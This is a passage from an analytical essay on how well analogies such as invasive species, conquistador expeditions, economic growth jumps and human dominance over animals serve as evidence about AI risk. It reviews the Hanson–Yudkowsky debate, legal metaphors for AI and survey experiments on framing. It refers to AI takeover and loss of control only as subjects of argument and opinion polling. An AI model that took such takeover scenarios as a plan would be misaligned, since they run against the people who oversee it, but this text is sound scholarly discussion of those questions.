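Biologists have done this kind of counting for invasive species. Under an old rule of thumb, about 10% of introduced species establish themselves and about 10% of those spread widely, or one in 100 overall. In 2005 Jonathan Jeschke and David Strayer checked this for freshwater fish, birds and mammals that people had moved between Europe and North America. They found that about half of the introduced species established themselves and about half of those spread widely. That is a base rate of about one in four, roughly 25 times the rate under the rule of thumb.

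Rabbits, which are on the essay's list, first reached Australia in 1788. People brought in more over the next seventy years, but none of these overran the mainland. Joel Alves and colleagues found in 2022 that the later invasion came from a single shipment to an estate in Victoria in 1859. They suspect that it succeeded because those rabbits had wild ancestry, while most of the earlier ones were tame. Finding this explanation required studying the rabbits that failed as well as those that succeeded.

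A fairer sample of conquests would select cases by how they began. A historian could list every armed European expedition that landed in someone else's territory between 1492 and 1600, and record its size, weapons, allies and exposure to disease. The historian would decide in advance what counted as success and check each case after 10 and 50 years. The list would need several kinds of records, because royal licences to conquer, for example, would leave out Cortés, whose orders were only to trade and explore. Expeditions that copied or depended on one another could not count as fully separate cases. The sample would still cover only European expeditions, not all attempts by a small group to take over a large society.

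### Which past events belong together?

Even a complete count does little to help predict a new case that works differently. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in 2008. Hanson recommended the "outside view", which means setting aside the details of a case and asking how similar cases turned out. He put AI in the same class as the arrival of humans, farming and industry. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 900 years among farmers and every 15 years in the industrial age. Growth became about 280 times faster with farming and another 60 times faster with industry. A similar jump now would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months.

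Yudkowsky objected in "Surface Analogies and Deep Causes" that similar appearances don't produce similar results. A computer chip adds numbers because its designers understood addition and arranged the transistors to carry it out, not because it looks like an abacus. He accepted the outside view, which predicts a case from how similar cases turned out, where the same causes are at work each time. For example, past students' delays in finishing a thesis are a good guide to how late the next student will be. But he expected an AI that improved itself to work so differently from farms and factories that we could learn little about it from their growth rates.

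One of his examples has aged badly. He mocked researchers who expected a program to think because it was a neural network "just like the human brain", and pointed out that earthworms have neurons too. Neural networks now power all the leading AI systems. He could fairly answer that they needed far more than a resemblance to brains, including better training methods and much faster chips. Even so, the people who took the resemblance seriously were pursuing an approach that later worked.

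That November, Hanson replied in "Abstraction, Not Analogy" that every explanation leaves out some details. To work out how hard a hammer hits, we need its length and the mass of its head, but not its colour. He preferred simplifications that had already worked in many other cases, such as those economists use to study growth. This is a good answer to the charge of relying on appearances, but he was predicting a third jump in growth from only two earlier ones, which is a very small sample. The weakness of Yudkowsky's method was that it needed a model of how a self-improving AI works, and nobody had been able to test one.

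### Metaphors in law and policy

An analogy can affect what people do even if it is poor evidence. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI law and policy, surveyed 55 analogies for AI in LawAI's *AI is Like…*, published in 2023. They include a tool, a brain, a parrot, an alien, a slave and a nuclear weapon. The list has neither jets nor conquistadors, but Maas doesn't claim it is complete.

He describes five stages at which a metaphor can influence what happens to a technology. The first is invention. Calling electric vehicles "computers on wheels", for example, may have helped keep engineers and investors interested after General Motors cancelled an early model. Second, a metaphor affects who studies the technology, as when the likeness between software code and legal text drew lawyers into research on code. Third, it can help put an issue on the political agenda. Campaigners against blinding lasers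 and landmines succeeded partly by emphasising the terrible injuries these weapons cause, but this worked less well against "killer robots". Fourth, a metaphor suggests which rules to use. If AI is seen as a product, product safety law seems to fit, although that law may miss dangers that arise during development. Finally, a metaphor can influence how legislators and judges decide the law applies.

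Chatbots show how much can depend on this last stage. Section 230 of a 1996 American law protects online services from liability for what their users post. If a chatbot accuses a real person of a crime it made up, a court could compare the chatbot to a search engine, which might give the company some protection, or decide that the chatbot created the content, which could make the company liable. The false statement and the harm would be the same either way. The US Supreme Court could have clarified the law's reach in two cases in 2023 but avoided the question.

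Most of Maas's evidence consists of historical cases, where it is hard to separate the effect of a metaphor from the interests of the people who chose it. Social media companies, for instance, prefer to be called "technology companies" rather than "media companies" because the law treats the two differently.

### Do analogies change people's minds?

Experiments can isolate the effect of wording, but their results conflict. In 2011 Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky reported that people who read about crime as a "beast" were more likely to recommend tougher policing than people who read about it as a "virus". LawAI notes that tougher policing was the more popular answer in both groups. Gerard Steen and colleagues repeated the test in four experiments in 2014 and added a version without a metaphor. They found that reading any of the versions made people favour tougher policing.

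The largest recent experiment on how wording affects views of AI had a similar result. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) analysed responses from 815 people in the United States. Most of them read seven or eight pages about chatbots or recommendation systems, in versions that either described the systems in human terms or avoided doing so. Across both technologies, the evidence favoured no meaningful difference on 12 of 13 measures, including fear of losing control to AI, and was unclear on the other.

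A separate group of 97 participants read articles that warned of catastrophic harm from AI. Afterwards they thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues report Bayes factors of about 147,000 for the effect on society and 37 for safety testing. A Bayes factor measures how much better the answers fit a real change in opinion than no change, but not how large the change was. The result for safety testing is less certain than it looks, because participants answered different questions before and after reading. Even in this group, the evidence on whether fear of losing control changed was inconclusive.

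An older survey experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, did find that people who read about AI as social progress supported it more than people who read about it as Pandora's box. But one description was favourable and the other was a warning, so the metaphor may not have caused the difference. Pictures of menacing film robots had no effect on their own.

Other research has different aims. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports that 21% of participants in a test of definitions said afterwards that their understanding of AI had changed. The best two definitions made people think of AI less as a conscious being. The institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends calling AI an "echo" or an "amplifier", but only to explain how it spreads existing social bias. For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues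 asked Americans for their own metaphors for AI. According to Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI*, they collected more than 12,000 over a year and found that the warmth and competence in people's metaphors predicted how much they trusted AI. But this may be because people who already trust AI choose friendlier metaphors.

The closest test of the comparisons with animals and conquerors is an informal poll that Katja Grace and Nathan Young ran in 2024. They asked about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main round, how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or take away much of humanity's power. Each person then read one of eleven short arguments and answered again. One argument, called the "second species argument" in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, starts from human dominance over other animals, as the gorilla problem does.

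In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points, compared with an average starting estimate of 24% across the polls. The second species argument raised estimates less than arguments about people misusing AI or about the speed of change. But only about 45 people would have read each argument, so the ranking could easily be due to chance. Participants also rated a control argument, which claimed only that AI would contribute to music production, third most compelling of the eleven arguments.

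None of these experiments shows whether the analogies with jets, gorillas or conquistadors change people's views of AI risk. To find out, researchers would have to give one group an argument with one of these analogies and another group the same argument without it. Nobody appears to have published such a test.
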